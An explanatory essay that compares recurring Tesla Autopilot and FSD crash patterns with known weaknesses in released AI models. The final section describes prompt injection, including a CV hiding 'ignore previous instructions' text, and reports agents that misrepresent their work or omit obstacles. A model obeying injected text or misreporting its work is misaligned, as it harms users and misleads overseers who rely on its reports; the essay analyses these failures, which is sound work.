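# Accepted failures in driver assistance and what they warn about general-purpose AI

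## Driver assistance, general-purpose AI and the idea of an accepted failure

Driver-assistance systems take over part of the driving while a person stays responsible for all of it. Some only warn of a collision or brake in an emergency. Others steer, accelerate and brake for as long as the driver lets them. Carmakers have sold these steering systems for about ten years, knowing that the cameras, radar and software could not reliably handle certain ordinary situations, and the same few kinds of crash have kept happening. The best-known systems come from Tesla, the US electric carmaker: Autopilot, and the more ambitious Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed 1.7 million paying FSD customers in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

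Developers of general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding agents, also release products with weaknesses they know about, and they defend doing so with arguments that carmakers used before them. Driving provides a decade of crash investigations and recalls for checking those arguments. Cars and AI models differ a good deal, so the lessons may not fully apply.

### Who watches the road

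SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, and US regulators have adopted its scale. *Levels of Automation*, a public chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes them. At Level 0 the car offers warnings and momentary help. At Level 1 it either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both at once. At all three levels the human drives and monitors the road. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within a limited service area, and nobody needs to take over. Level 5 has no such limit. "Driverless" here means Level 4.

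According to SAE's chart, reproduced in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the person in the driver's seat of a Level 2 vehicle is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". A level therefore describes how driving duties are divided, and indicates little about how well the system drives. A Level 2 system may complete a long trip without any correction and still be Level 2. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines the human's role by what the system's design expects, whatever the human actually does. A driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is negligent but still the driver. The definitions establish who should be watching the road, but whether anyone is watching is an empirical question.

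Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is partial automation, which leaves the driver responsible. Since 3 September 2026 the company has also run a small number of Cybercabs commercially in Austin, Texas. Passengers cannot be responsible for steering these cars, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### Where a system should work, and what makes it fail

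Every driving system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions for which its makers designed it. The car does not always enforce this domain. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes an example. Tesla's owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering was for highways with entry and exit ramps. The software distinguished between kinds of road when it capped the car's speed, but it did not block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, so drivers could switch it on there, as the driver in the crash under investigation did.

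The difference grows when there is no human driver. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a law professor at Miami, point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that engineers have traditionally relied on an operator's judgement to stay within the domain, as a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. They argue that a vehicle with no driver has to keep itself inside its domain and also needs a safe response for when conditions change suddenly and put it outside.

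Inside the domain, a system can still meet what engineers call a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a limit of its sensors or software into dangerous behaviour. For example, when a car that perceives the road only through cameras drives towards a low sun, glare can hide a slower car ahead. The software then keeps the car's speed because it detects nothing to brake for, even though no part has failed. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) lists the blinding of cameras by direct sunlight among the inherent limits of sensors, along with the "ghost" objects that sometimes appear in radar data.

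The industry needed a second safety standard for failures of this sort. The older one, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, where a part fails or the software departs from its design. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm from a system whose specification was incomplete or whose technical ability fell short. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes how such a weakness leads to harm. A condition in the traffic scene activates the weakness, the car behaves hazardously, and harm may follow if there is something nearby to hit. The paper gives the example of a radar sensor with too narrow a field of view, which works well on straight roads but detects a slower car late on a bend. A weakness of this kind can go unnoticed for many miles and then appear whenever the two or three circumstances that trigger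 it coincide.

Low sun is also hard to exclude from a design domain, since drivers face it on any clear morning or evening. In a letter to Tesla about nine FSD crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA (2026) described glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, and said the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what the system could handle.

### The regulator and the investigator

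NHTSA and the NTSB both investigate crashes, but they have different powers. NHTSA writes vehicle safety standards and enforces the rules on defects. It does not approve vehicles before manufacture. Makers certify their own cars and the agency acts afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. It can open a preliminary evaluation, raise it to an engineering analysis and demand a company's records. In its 2026 letter, the agency asked Tesla for emails, meeting notes and test data connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thought relevant to what Tesla understood about relying on cameras alone. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it asks the maker for a recall. If the maker refuses, the agency may issue an initial decision that the defect exists, according to its parent, the Department of Transportation, and it can order a recall.

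The NTSB investigates particular accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations. It is independent of the regulator and cannot issue orders. When a Nissan owner complained to it about their car, the NTSB (2025) replied that it had no authority to enforce regulations and forwarded the letter to NHTSA. The NTSB also does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages arising from the accident.

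NHTSA and the NTSB can reach different findings about the same crash. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. NHTSA investigated whether the car had a defect and closed the case in January 2017 without finding one. It concluded that the systems had performed as designed and that no manufacturer it contacted had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic. The NTSB investigated why the crash happened, and in September 2017 it cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also cited a contributing factor that a search for malfunctions would miss, an operational design that let the driver disengage for long stretches. That month the NTSB asked NHTSA to define a method for verifying that makers of Level 2 systems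 build in safeguards. NHTSA's published list of open recommendations includes that request and one from March 2020 to evaluate whether Autopilot's operating limits pose an unreasonable risk.

### General-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can put to many uses its developer did not specify. The most common kind, the large language model, learns from very large quantities of text to produce more of it. The same model can draft a letter and debug a payroll program. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models and are called frontier developers.

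Nobody writes the behaviour of such a model line by line. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress that engineers arrive at the behaviour of machine-learning systems experimentally, from a large but limited set of training examples, and that the inner workings stay opaque. A developer therefore cannot tell from a design document what the model will get wrong, and has to find out by testing and then from users.

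Developers share some of this knowledge with the public in two kinds of document. A system card, published with a model, describes the model's tests, abilities and known weaknesses. A usage policy sets rules for what people may do with the model, so it resembles the warnings in a car's manual. The system card is closer to an engineer's account of the product, which carmakers seldom publish for a driving system.

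How much harm a model's weakness does depends heavily on what the model is connected to and how people check its work. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, so an invented court case causes trouble only once somebody relies on it. An agent is a model that its developer or user has connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. It works through a task in steps, and each step takes effect as it happens. If a web page contains hidden text that the model treats as an instruction from its user, which is called prompt injection, a chatbot gives a bad answer, but an agent may send a file to the wrong person. Some users approve every step an agent takes, while others look only at the finished work.

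### Three tests for an accepted failure

Bloomfield and Rushby say a system fails when it departs from behaviour that its makers specified or that people implicitly expect. Autopilot failed in the second sense at Williston. It did what its designers had specified, but people expect a car that is steering itself not to drive into a truck.

A failure mode is a particular way of failing, and it counts as accepted if it passes three tests:

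1. The maker knows about it.
2. It recurs, or the maker can expect it to recur.
3. The maker keeps the product in service and gives a justification for doing so.

A company can learn of a failure from the design, from testing or from an earlier accident, and it need not know when or where the next one will happen. Recurrence distinguishes a standing weakness from a freak event. The company also has to state its justification, in a manual, a system card or a reply to a regulator, because leaving a known hazard in place without explanation is neglect or concealment.

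The failure to identify crossing trucks is a clear example of an accepted failure. The NTSB concluded that the automation on the Williston car was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and that no Level 2 technology of the time could do so reliably. Trucks turn across ordinary highways every day, and more fatal crashes of the same type followed. Koopman and Widen report Tesla's response that the design relies on the driver to avoid such situations, and add that the crashes keep happening.

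An unforeseen defect does not meet the tests for an accepted failure. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had tracked the front half of the bus and discarded its own detections of the rear half. If the operator did not know of this flaw until the crash, it had not accepted it. An operator that then repairs the software has dealt with a defect, but if it explains why the flaw is tolerable and sends the cars out again, the flaw is an accepted failure from that day on.

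Companies have an interest in calling failures unforeseen, so the label needs checking. After another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, the robotaxi struck her, stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. The company tried to portray this as an unforeseeable freak accident. Koopman and Widen are rightly unconvinced, because although the exact sequence was unusual, a car that has just hit someone clearly needs to locate that person before it moves.

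Weaknesses that shrink with each release, such as the trouble Tesla's FSD has with glare, are the hardest to classify. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla started work on an update to that software in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes under investigation if the cars had been running it. In November 2026 Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD, for which it claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, as Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports. That figure covers critical interventions in general, so it does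 not show how well the car now handles glare.

When a maker is still repairing a known weakness, the sensible rule is to treat whatever is left of it in the version shipped as an accepted failure. Improvement counts in favour of the decision to ship, and may count heavily, but the remaining weakness is still accepted. By this rule, FSD's weakness in glare probably qualifies, at least for the versions on the road during the investigation. Some doubt remains because NHTSA has not yet decided whether there is a defect, or established how much Tesla knew and when. The same rule applies to a language model that fabricates less often than its predecessor.

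Makers justify their accepted failures in three main ways. The argument from supervision is that a human is watching and will correct the system when it goes wrong. The argument from warnings is that the maker warned users about the limit, so those who ignored the warning are responsible. The argument from averages is that the system, over all its use, does less harm than whatever it replaces.

Accepting a known risk is often reasonable, and some risk is unavoidable because no sensor has unlimited range. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk, based on the moral standards of society. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some failures in new technologies, where people have to learn by doing, but not in systems whose failure would be irreversible or have very grave consequences for society. The emergency braking on the Williston car shows why a maker might ship a product with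 a known gap. In NHTSA's track tests, it avoided a crash in most rear-end scenarios but did not respond effectively to crossing vehicles. If Tesla had withheld it until it could handle crossing trucks, drivers would have lost the protection against rear-end crashes and been no safer at intersections.

Whether a failure is acceptable depends on whether its justification holds for the product as people use it. With emergency braking, the driver still does all the driving, so they are probably watching the road when a truck pulls out. Autopilot could not reliably detect the truck either, but above 45 mph its software at the time let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for one to five minutes before the first warning. The argument that the driver is supervising is therefore much weaker for Autopilot.

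## Perception limits that recurred in driver assistance, 2016 to 2026

In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, Teslas running Autopilot most often hit something directly in front of them. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the totals from the agency's Autopilot investigation, which ran from August 2021 to April 2024. By August 2023 the agency had examined 956 crashes in which someone had alleged, at least at first, that Autopilot was on. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

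Of the 956 crashes, NHTSA set aside 165 because another vehicle was at fault and 81 because Autopilot was not fully on or had no bearing on the crash. It could not reach a conclusion on another 131. Frontal crashes make up about 36 percent of the remaining 579 but 13 of the 14 fatal ones. In most of the others, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road (145) or left its lane after the driver had cancelled the automatic steering, apparently by accident, while the cruise control stayed on (111). The evidence for the later crashes is weaker because, from August 2022, the investigators worked mainly from Tesla's own accounts and had video and logs for only some cases.

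NHTSA did not publish a breakdown of what the cars hit. In the cases that investigators and police have described, the cars repeatedly hit trucks turning across a road or vehicles stopped on one, often at the scene of an earlier crash. A later group of crashes involved FSD and happened when glare, fog or dust obscured the cameras' view.

### Trucks across the road

The car in the Williston crash of May 2016 had one forward camera and one radar. Tesla said afterwards that Autopilot had not detected the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. A bright sky does not affect radar, but Musk said the software ignored radar returns resembling an overhead road sign, to stop cars braking for every sign they passed under. The side of a trailer, high off the ground with open space beneath it, can look much like a sign in radar data.

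Carmakers knew about this gap before the crash, and the fact that they shared it was a major factor when NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The agency added that closing a case is not a finding that no defect exists. Comparing a car with its rivals can reveal that its maker has fallen behind, but it will miss a weakness they all share.

Tesla had already changed the software in September 2016 with an update that let the radar trigger braking without confirmation from the camera, and that shut Autopilot off for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored repeated warnings. Musk said the update would probably have prevented the death at Williston.

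In March 2019, almost three years after Williston, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier. The car was a newer design, with eight cameras, a radar, and Tesla's own vision software instead of a supplier's. The NTSB found that neither the car nor the driver had braked or steered to avoid the truck. Tesla told the investigators that it had not designed the car's collision warning and emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic, which had also been true in 2016.

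Another fatal crash occurred in July 2023, when a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene as part of its Autopilot investigation and judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. The car was a 2023 model, built after Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model Y in 2021.

Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of crossing trucks when equipped with one camera and a radar, with eight cameras and a radar, and with cameras alone. NHTSA has not published what the Warrenton car's software detected, and the software fault may have differed from crash to crash. But Tesla kept letting drivers use Autopilot on roads where trucks cross, and none of its changes between 2016 and 2023 reliably prevented these crashes.

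### Stopped vehicles, barriers and emergency scenes

Stationary objects are difficult for a different reason. A radar measures how fast an object is approaching. For a car travelling at 65 mph, a parked fire engine, a bridge, a roadside sign and a metal drain cover all approach at 65 mph, and the ordinary radars that carmakers fit cannot locate them precisely enough, especially in height, to show which of them is in the lane. Because a car that braked for all of them would be undriveable, engineers commonly had the software discount radar returns from stationary objects unless the camera confirmed an obstacle. But the camera software may not recognise a fire engine parked at an angle, because the examples it learns from contain far more rear ends of moving cars.

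The problem is worst when a moving car has been hiding the stationary one. Tesla warned in its owner's manuals that the cruise control might not brake for a stopped vehicle, particularly if the car ahead moved aside and revealed it.

In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire truck in Culver City, California. The truck was stopped diagonally across the carpool lane of a freeway with its emergency lights on, after an earlier collision. According to the NTSB, the vehicle ahead of the Tesla changed lanes to go around the truck. The Tesla stayed in the lane and, with no car left to follow, its cruise control sped up toward the speed the driver had set. It hit the back of the truck at about 31 mph. Nobody was in the truck, and the driver reported no injury.

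Two months later, in Mountain View, California, a Model X on Autopilot hit a highway divider at about 70 mph, killing the driver. The software had lost the correct lane and steered into the wedge of paved ground between the main lanes and an exit ramp, then accelerated into the barrier. The driver had told his family that the car had veered towards the same place on earlier trips. The mistake began with the lane markings, but the collision-avoidance system also failed to respond to a large fixed object straight ahead.

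In May 2018, a Tesla that police said was on Autopilot hit and wrecked an empty, parked police car in Laguna Beach, California (Fortune, 2018). In August, a Tesla rear-ended a fire engine that had stopped on a freeway in San Jose with its lights on. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Driver in California Blames Autopilot for Firetruck Crash, Arrested for DUI* (2018), the driver told officers, "I think I had auto-pilot on." Police arrested him on suspicion of drunken driving. Tesla said it had not designed Autopilot to avoid a collision.

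NHTSA opened its investigation into these crashes in August 2021, more than three years after Culver City. It began with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, and covered about 765,000 vehicles, according to Digital Trends (2026). Within weeks Tesla released an update meant to detect flashing emergency lights at night and slow the car. NHTSA then asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for the change. The investigation ended with the December 2023 recall, which changed how Autopilot monitors drivers.

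Police cars at crash scenes have been hit since then too. In June 2024 an officer in Fullerton, California, was directing traffic around a fatal crash, with flares on the road and his patrol car's emergency lights on, when a Tesla hit the patrol car. The officer and a police dispatcher got out of the way. The Tesla's driver admitted that he was using the car's self-driving mode and his phone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024). Police did not establish whether he meant Autopilot or FSD.

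The most serious recent case happened on 13 October 2026 in Fairfield, California, where highway patrol officers had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 with flares and cones to investigate a fatal crash. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reports that a Tesla drove into the closure at freeway speed shortly before midnight and hit a patrol car from behind. Two officers standing near the patrol car ran clear. Two inside it were seriously injured but were released from the hospital the next day. The driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* adds that investigators did not think he was drunk.

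Nobody has yet publicly confirmed his account from the car's data, and a driver who has just injured two police officers has a reason to blame the car. The data also matters because drivers and police have both been wrong before. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, after its driver had engaged FSD, but the driver had manually overridden the system before the impact, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). In 2021, after a Tesla driver died hitting an overturned truck near Fontana, California's highway patrol announced that Autopilot had been on, then said a day later that it had not yet confirmed this, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*.

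If the logs do show that FSD was in control at Fairfield, the crash will be important evidence, because it would mean that a weakness documented in 2018 persisted in a product newer and much more capable than Autopilot. If they show that the driver had overridden FSD or never switched it on, Fairfield does not belong in this series, but the earlier crashes still do.

### Glare, fog and dust after the removal of radar

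Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would build new cars without a forward radar and rely on cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. When radar and camera disagree, the software has to choose which to use, and a wrong choice means either a missed obstacle or a sudden stop for no reason, usually called phantom braking. In *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, Fred Lambert, the editor of the electric vehicle news site Electrek, describes messages in which Musk gave him this argument for removing radar. Musk conceded that a high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information.

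Musk's case against ordinary radar has some merit, because the weaknesses with overhead and stationary objects that contributed to the earlier crashes were partly weaknesses of radar. But radar works in fog, dust and low sun, where cameras do not, and it measures distance and speed directly. Tesla's remedy after Williston had been to rely on radar more. Some of the company's engineers reportedly warned Musk in 2021 that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, and he overruled them. Lambert, a persistent critic of Tesla's approach, replies to Musk that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Dropping radar also did not end phantom braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened a separate investigation after 354 owners of recent Model 3 and Model Y cars had complained of it in nine months.

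Without radar, much depends on the software Tesla introduced to detect a degraded camera view and alert the driver. This software is hard to build well because it has to estimate from a bad picture how much the picture leaves out, and a car hidden in glare leaves little trace in the image. If the alert goes off too easily, drivers get false alarms and learn to ignore it, but if Tesla makes it less sensitive, some drivers get no warning at all.

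On 28 November 2023 a Tesla with FSD on struck and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and the reason for the delay is not public. Tesla began updating the detection software the next day, probably because of the report, but NHTSA has not said that the two are connected.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of four crashes involving Tesla's FSD in conditions "such as sun glare, fog, or airborne dust". It described the possible defect broadly, as a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency had narrowed the possible defect to a failure to detect the degraded view and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert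 the driver until immediately before the impact. In the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The nine crashes are few for that many vehicles, but there may have been more. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

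Tesla estimates that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes and would have made no difference to the other six. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that another remedy, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the problem with glare. This technique feeds the software raw readings from the camera sensor before ordinary image processing discards detail. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the technique or which cars had it. The technique may work well against glare, but it is less likely to help with fog or dust, where much of the light from a hazard never reaches the camera.

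In July 2026, NHTSA followed up with *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which has 24 numbered requests. In the fourth, NHTSA asked for the material behind "Radar Saves Us", the internal document that Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation, and asked how that document relates to any design changes.

The contents of "Radar Saves Us" are not public. Electrek argues that the document almost certainly holds Tesla's own analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss. The title and the agency's interest make that a reasonable guess, but it is unconfirmed. An engineer might have written the document to argue for keeping radar, or to collect cases for testing whether cameras could replace it, and NHTSA asked for the surrounding material partly to find out. If it was a warning that Tesla set aside, the company would have known of the limit before the crashes, and it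 would be much harder to call the weakness unforeseen.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA's letter also requests the reasons for this and any study of how it affected drivers' ability to respond. The agency wants details of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including any effect on how often the system missed real hazards. Reducing false alarms can make a car both more pleasant to drive and more dangerous, so the answers to these requests could matter as much as the radar document.

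Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. Neither the company nor NHTSA appears to have published a reply, and the agency does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case since.

### The same limits in other makers' cars

Other companies' cars have these blind spots too. In the manual for its Pilot Assist system, Volvo warned of a situation close to what happened in Culver City. If a moving car ahead pulled aside and exposed a stationary one, the system would ignore the stationary car and accelerate to its set speed, and the driver would have to brake.

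Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, has a similar record on stopped vehicles. In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and both crashes were fatal. NHTSA opened an investigation and upgraded it in January 2025. The agency reported that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph and above, to limit false detections. Ford had made the same compromise as Tesla, although BlueCruise monitors the driver's eyes.

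The public figures don't show whether Tesla's cars have these crashes more often than other makers' cars. Most of the other makers that NHTSA questioned rely on customers to report crashes, while Tesla receives some reports automatically from its cars, so comparing raw counts would be unfair to Tesla. The agency instead compared the designs and called Tesla an industry outlier because it combined a weak check on the driver's attention with a system that was permissive about where and how it would operate. That criticism does not address the perception problem, and makers whose systems have similar blind spots differ mostly in how they supervise the driver.

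### Tesla's defence

Tesla holds the driver responsible for seeing what the system does not. It states on its website that its driving features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*. California's highway patrol also holds drivers legally responsible, and repeated after the Fairfield crash that technology does not relieve them of their duties. Tesla has been less careful in other public statements. When a post described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA has asked Tesla to justify that statement, among others.

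Tesla also maintains that cameras with better software are enough. It is right that people drive with little besides their eyes, but the software is not yet good enough. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that the hardest thing to detect at night is a low-contrast animal in weak light, such as a small dark one on grey asphalt, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Waymo's driverless taxis carry 13 cameras, four laser sensors (lidar) and six radars. Waymo has evidently decided not to depend on cameras alone, though this does not prove that they can never suffice.

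Tesla also argues that each version improves, which is probably true of FSD as a whole. The company claims that version 15, whose release began in November 2026, is better at recognizing road debris and small animals and, according to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, at adapting to bad weather. It advertises a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions but has not explained how it calculated this figure or given the number of interventions before and after. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* reports that the cabin camera used for driver monitoring should work for more drivers wearing hats and sunglasses, and that the attention checks become less strict in the faster driving profiles. Tesla has not published crash figures by type and software version, which would show whether version 15 hits fewer stopped vehicles or warns drivers earlier in fog.

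## Known weaknesses in released AI models

Frontier developers' system cards usually compare a new model with earlier ones on tests of particular weaknesses, and some include results from outside testers. OpenAI published a detailed example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. The card mostly compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

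The card covers fabrication, prompt injection and agents that exceed their authority. OpenAI reported progress on all three, acknowledged that failures remained, and released the model.

### Fabrication

A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, and the paper says such errors "continue to plague the field, and are still present in the latest models".

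Kalai and colleagues trace false output to both stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to produce text resembling an enormous body of writing. They compare this with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this by accepting the statements to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. It sorts badly where the training text contains no pattern that separates true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that its rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting mistakes.

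A language model can get a person's birthday wrong because nothing about the name predicts the date, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. It will rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, since that date appears many times in the training text, but an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how many are missing altogether, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. The true rate is probably higher, because the proof assumes that the training text is free of errors, and real text is not.

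Some errors have other causes and are easier to remove. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", because models process text in chunks of several letters. A later DeepSeek model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better reasoning cannot supply facts from an obituary the model never saw, so the only honest answer to a question about them is "I don't know".

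Developers could teach a model to say "I don't know" in the second stage of training, post-training, which refines its behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and have a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one admits ignorance on the remaining 30 and the other guesses, the first scores 70 and the second about 73, so the second ranks higher despite making about 27 false statements.

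The authors propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure expects to lose a point by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 95 percent sure expects to gain half a point. In the example above, the honest model still scores 70 and the guessing model falls to −170.

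In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to a passable answer containing fabrications.

The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much of the fabrication in released models comes from benchmark scoring. Developers choose the rewards in training, and no leaderboard forces them to reward guessing. At most, leaderboards put honest models at a commercial disadvantage, because a cautious model looks worse than its rivals. Blaming benchmark scoring also suits developers, because it spreads responsibility across the whole field.

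*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations for fabrication in its survey of causes. The first is that human raters in post-training tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree. The second is a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of fabrication on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid fabricating by answering from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise saying that it did not know. Such a system would be of little use as a general-purpose product, so the developer has to decide how many unanswered questions its users will tolerate. The same survey cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, which could inform that decision.

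Measurements of the current error rate are less informative than the theory. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. It says Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported error. It also warns that these conversations are unusually prone to fabrication, so the results do not show how often ordinary answers are wrong.

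Users can only report errors they notice, so the test leaves out the fabrications that fooled them, which are the most likely to do harm. The test also consists of questions that earlier models got wrong, so a new model could do better on it without being more accurate in general. Astra probably fabricates less than its predecessor, but it is unclear how much less in everyday use.

Agents can also give false accounts of their work, such as reporting a test they never ran. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke such behaviour, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

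Fabrication meets the three criteria for an accepted failure. OpenAI knows about it, its researchers have shown why it should be expected to recur, and the company keeps releasing models on the grounds that each makes fewer errors than the last. The researchers can also describe one condition that triggers it, a question about something the training text mentioned once or not at all.

### Prompt injection

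Prompt injection is possible because a language model processes its instructions and the material it works on together. When someone asks an assistant to summarise an email, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Labels may mark where the email begins and ends, but they are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat the text between them differently. If the email contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it.

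In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview. The model follows the hidden text as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

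David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of a query before any outside text arrives, so the database can never interpret the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because inside them there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train models to give priority to their real instructions, mark outside text as data, and try to detect attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology does not make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises organisations to beware of any product that claims to stop it.

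Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection, and that an attack success rate of 1 percent would still be a meaningful risk. OpenAI said the next month, in writing about the agent in its Atlas browser, that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering.

Developers have nevertheless made prompt injection much harder to exploit. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which invents malicious instructions for the model to resist. In OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside content, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with Astra. OpenAI has also retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass almost everything in them.

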